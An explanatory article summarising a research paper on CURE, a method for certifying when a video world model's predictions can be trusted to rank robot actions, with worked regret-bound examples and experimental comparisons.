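*Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) proposes CURE, a method for assessing whether a planner's predictions rank actions reliably. It measures a decision by its regret, which is how much worse the chosen action turns out than the best available one. Regret is scaled so that the best action scores 0 and a random action scores 1 on average.

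In one example, a planner must choose a movement that brings the red tip of a simulated arm to a target. One model generates a sharp video of the tip reaching the target, but the arm misses when it makes that movement. Another model's video shows a blurred arm, yet the planner chooses the best action when using this model.

CURE starts from an upper limit on regret:

regret ≤ model error × support mismatch + loss in predicted score

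The model error is the error in the predicted scores, minus any error that all the actions share, because a shared error can't change their ranking.

Support describes how well the training data cover the actions that the planner considers. To measure it, Kim and colleagues give each action a weight:

weight = planner's probability of taking the action / action's share of the recordings

If the planner always takes an action that makes up 1% of the recordings, that action's weight is 100. The support mismatch is the distance between the planner's weights and those of a perfect planner. It is large when the two planners choose different actions and either action is rare in the recordings.

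The last term is the predicted score of the truly best action minus that of the action the planner chooses. It can be positive if the planner avoids the action with the highest predicted score because that action is unfamiliar, as the main planner in these experiments does.

### The certificate, worked through

This limit depends on the best action, which nobody knows in advance. Kim and colleagues therefore compare the planner with each fixed action in turn:

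certificate = predicted advantage over the fixed action − model error × support mismatch

The researchers trust the model if the certificate stays above a small negative tolerance for every fixed action, because the predicted advantage is then large enough to outweigh the likely error.

Suppose a robot can push a cup gently or hard, and every scene is alike. The model predicts a score of 0.9 for the gentle push and 0.6 for the hard one, and its error is 0.1. The planner always chooses the gentle push, so its predicted advantage over the hard push is 0.3. For a planner that always takes one action, the mismatch simplifies to

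√(1 / share of gentle pushes + 1 / share of hard pushes)

| Hard pushes in the recordings | Support mismatch | Error × mismatch | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | √(1/0.8 + 1/0.2) = 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.3 − 0.25 = 0.05 |
| 1% | √(1/0.99 + 1/0.01) ≈ 10 | 1.0 | 0.3 − 1.0 = −0.7 |

The predicted scores are the same in both rows. With 20% hard pushes, the data support choosing the gentle push. With 1%, the data include too few hard pushes for the model's low score for them to be reliable, and the certificate fails. The mismatch would be just as large if the model scored the rare push higher, so the certificate also guards against choosing a rare action that the model overrates.

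### Four responses

CURE stands for Certify, Upweight, Rollout, Explore. Certify means computing the certificate to decide whether to trust the model at all.

Upweight means retraining the model with more weight on rare actions. Another version focuses on the actions the planner tends to choose. Since upweighting can also add noise, CURE compares these models with the ordinary one and keeps whichever has the certificate with the largest margin.

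Rollout means using more computation to make a decision, by testing more actions or averaging more predictions of each. CURE does this only when the leading actions have enough support in the data and their scores are too close to tell apart.

Explore means performing rarely recorded actions, adding the results to the training data and retraining. If CURE required each action to make up at least 5% of the recordings in the cup example, 10 hard pushes in 1,000 recordings would be 40 too few. CURE divides its collection budget among actions in proportion to these shortfalls.

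Kim and colleagues tested this mainly with a small video model of 28 million parameters. They controlled support by making the recordings depart from a default action in 25% of clips for high support, 5% for partial and 0.5% for low.

In simulated Language-Table, CURE classified 22% of decisions as trustworthy. These had an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest. When Kim and colleagues instead selected the 22% with the most accurate video, measured by PSNR, those decisions had a regret of 0.49, worse than the 0.26 of the rest. In a MuJoCo task where an arm pushes a block, the decisions CURE classified as trustworthy had an average regret of 0.07, compared with 0.38 for the others.

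Part of this separation comes from pooling models with different amounts of support. CURE marked 4% of decisions as trusted at low support and 37% at high support, where even the ordinary model does well. But the certificate also helped within a single model, where its correlation with regret was −0.40 and PSNR's was close to zero.

| Average regret over four tasks | Low support | Partial support | High support |
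|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| More rollouts only | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| New data only | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Ten models, scored cautiously | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| CURE | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.11 |

New data made by far the largest difference at low support. CURE's lead over a cautious score from ten models is smaller, though CURE needs only one model at decision time.

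Kim and colleagues also found that the choice of new data matters. In Language-Table, adding 300 clips of poorly supported actions lowered regret from 0.73 to about 0.3, while collecting data where the model was most uncertain lowered it to 0.38. This result conflicts somewhat with Hansen and Wang's use of the model's own warning signal. The two groups used different signals and tasks, and neither tried the other's method, so it isn't clear which would work better on a large video model.

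For a single decision, the certificate's guarantee covers only actions with enough support in the data, so a much better action may exist that was never recorded. The certificate also estimates the model's error from recordings similar to the training data. If both contain the same labelling mistake, as the Wall data did, the estimated error could be low even though the plans fail.

The experiments also involve a simpler task than most robot planning. The planner chooses one action from a fixed set for the whole video, and nearly all the tests were in simulation. For the real Language-Table videos, another learned model had to estimate what untried actions would have done. The results still held for the pretrained generator CogVideoX-2B, with a regret of 0.016 for trusted decisions and 0.245 for the rest.

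### When more search helps

More planning at test time improved results in World-In-World. As the average number of predicted futures per recognition episode rose from 3 to 11, success with SVD rose from 53.4% to 61.0%. Kim and colleagues found a similar benefit at partial support, where testing 128 actions instead of 16 lowered regret from 0.45 to 0.30 with the ordinary model and from 0.39 to 0.18 with the upweighted model, which concentrates on the planner's choices. At low support, the same increase barely changed the ordinary model's regret (0.75 and 0.77).

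These results are consistent because World-In-World's agents compared only a few, mostly familiar plans. The recognition agent chose between two four-step plans. With three possible movements (forward, left and right), there are only 3⁴ = 81 such plans, and the further training used about 40,000 clips. If the clips covered the plans evenly, each plan would have almost 500 examples. A wide search over a robot's continuous movements is much more likely to include actions with hardly any training examples.

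In the recognition task, the VLM also used the predicted views to help identify the object, so some of the gain from extra predictions may have come from better evidence instead of a better choice of movement. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested the effect of more predictions only on this task.

Averaging more predictions of each action has the same limit, because it can't correct an error that all the predictions share. In Kim and colleagues' tests, going from 1 to 16 predictions per action lowered regret from 0.17 to 0.12 at partial support, but regret stayed above 0.68 at low support.

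Longer search can also make plans worse, as it did on Wall. The results probably differ because Kim and colleagues draw candidates from a fixed set of actions, while each round of CEM can move the search further into a region where the model is wrong.

Considering only a few familiar candidates avoids much of this risk but doesn't guarantee a gain. Cosmos Policy's proposals were nearly identical, and choosing among them brought almost no improvement. World-In-World's agents never compared more than five plans at a time, so its results don't show whether comparing more would keep helping. Repeating its manipulation tests with hundreds of candidates, some common in the training data and some rare, would show whether large video models lose their advantage on the rare ones.
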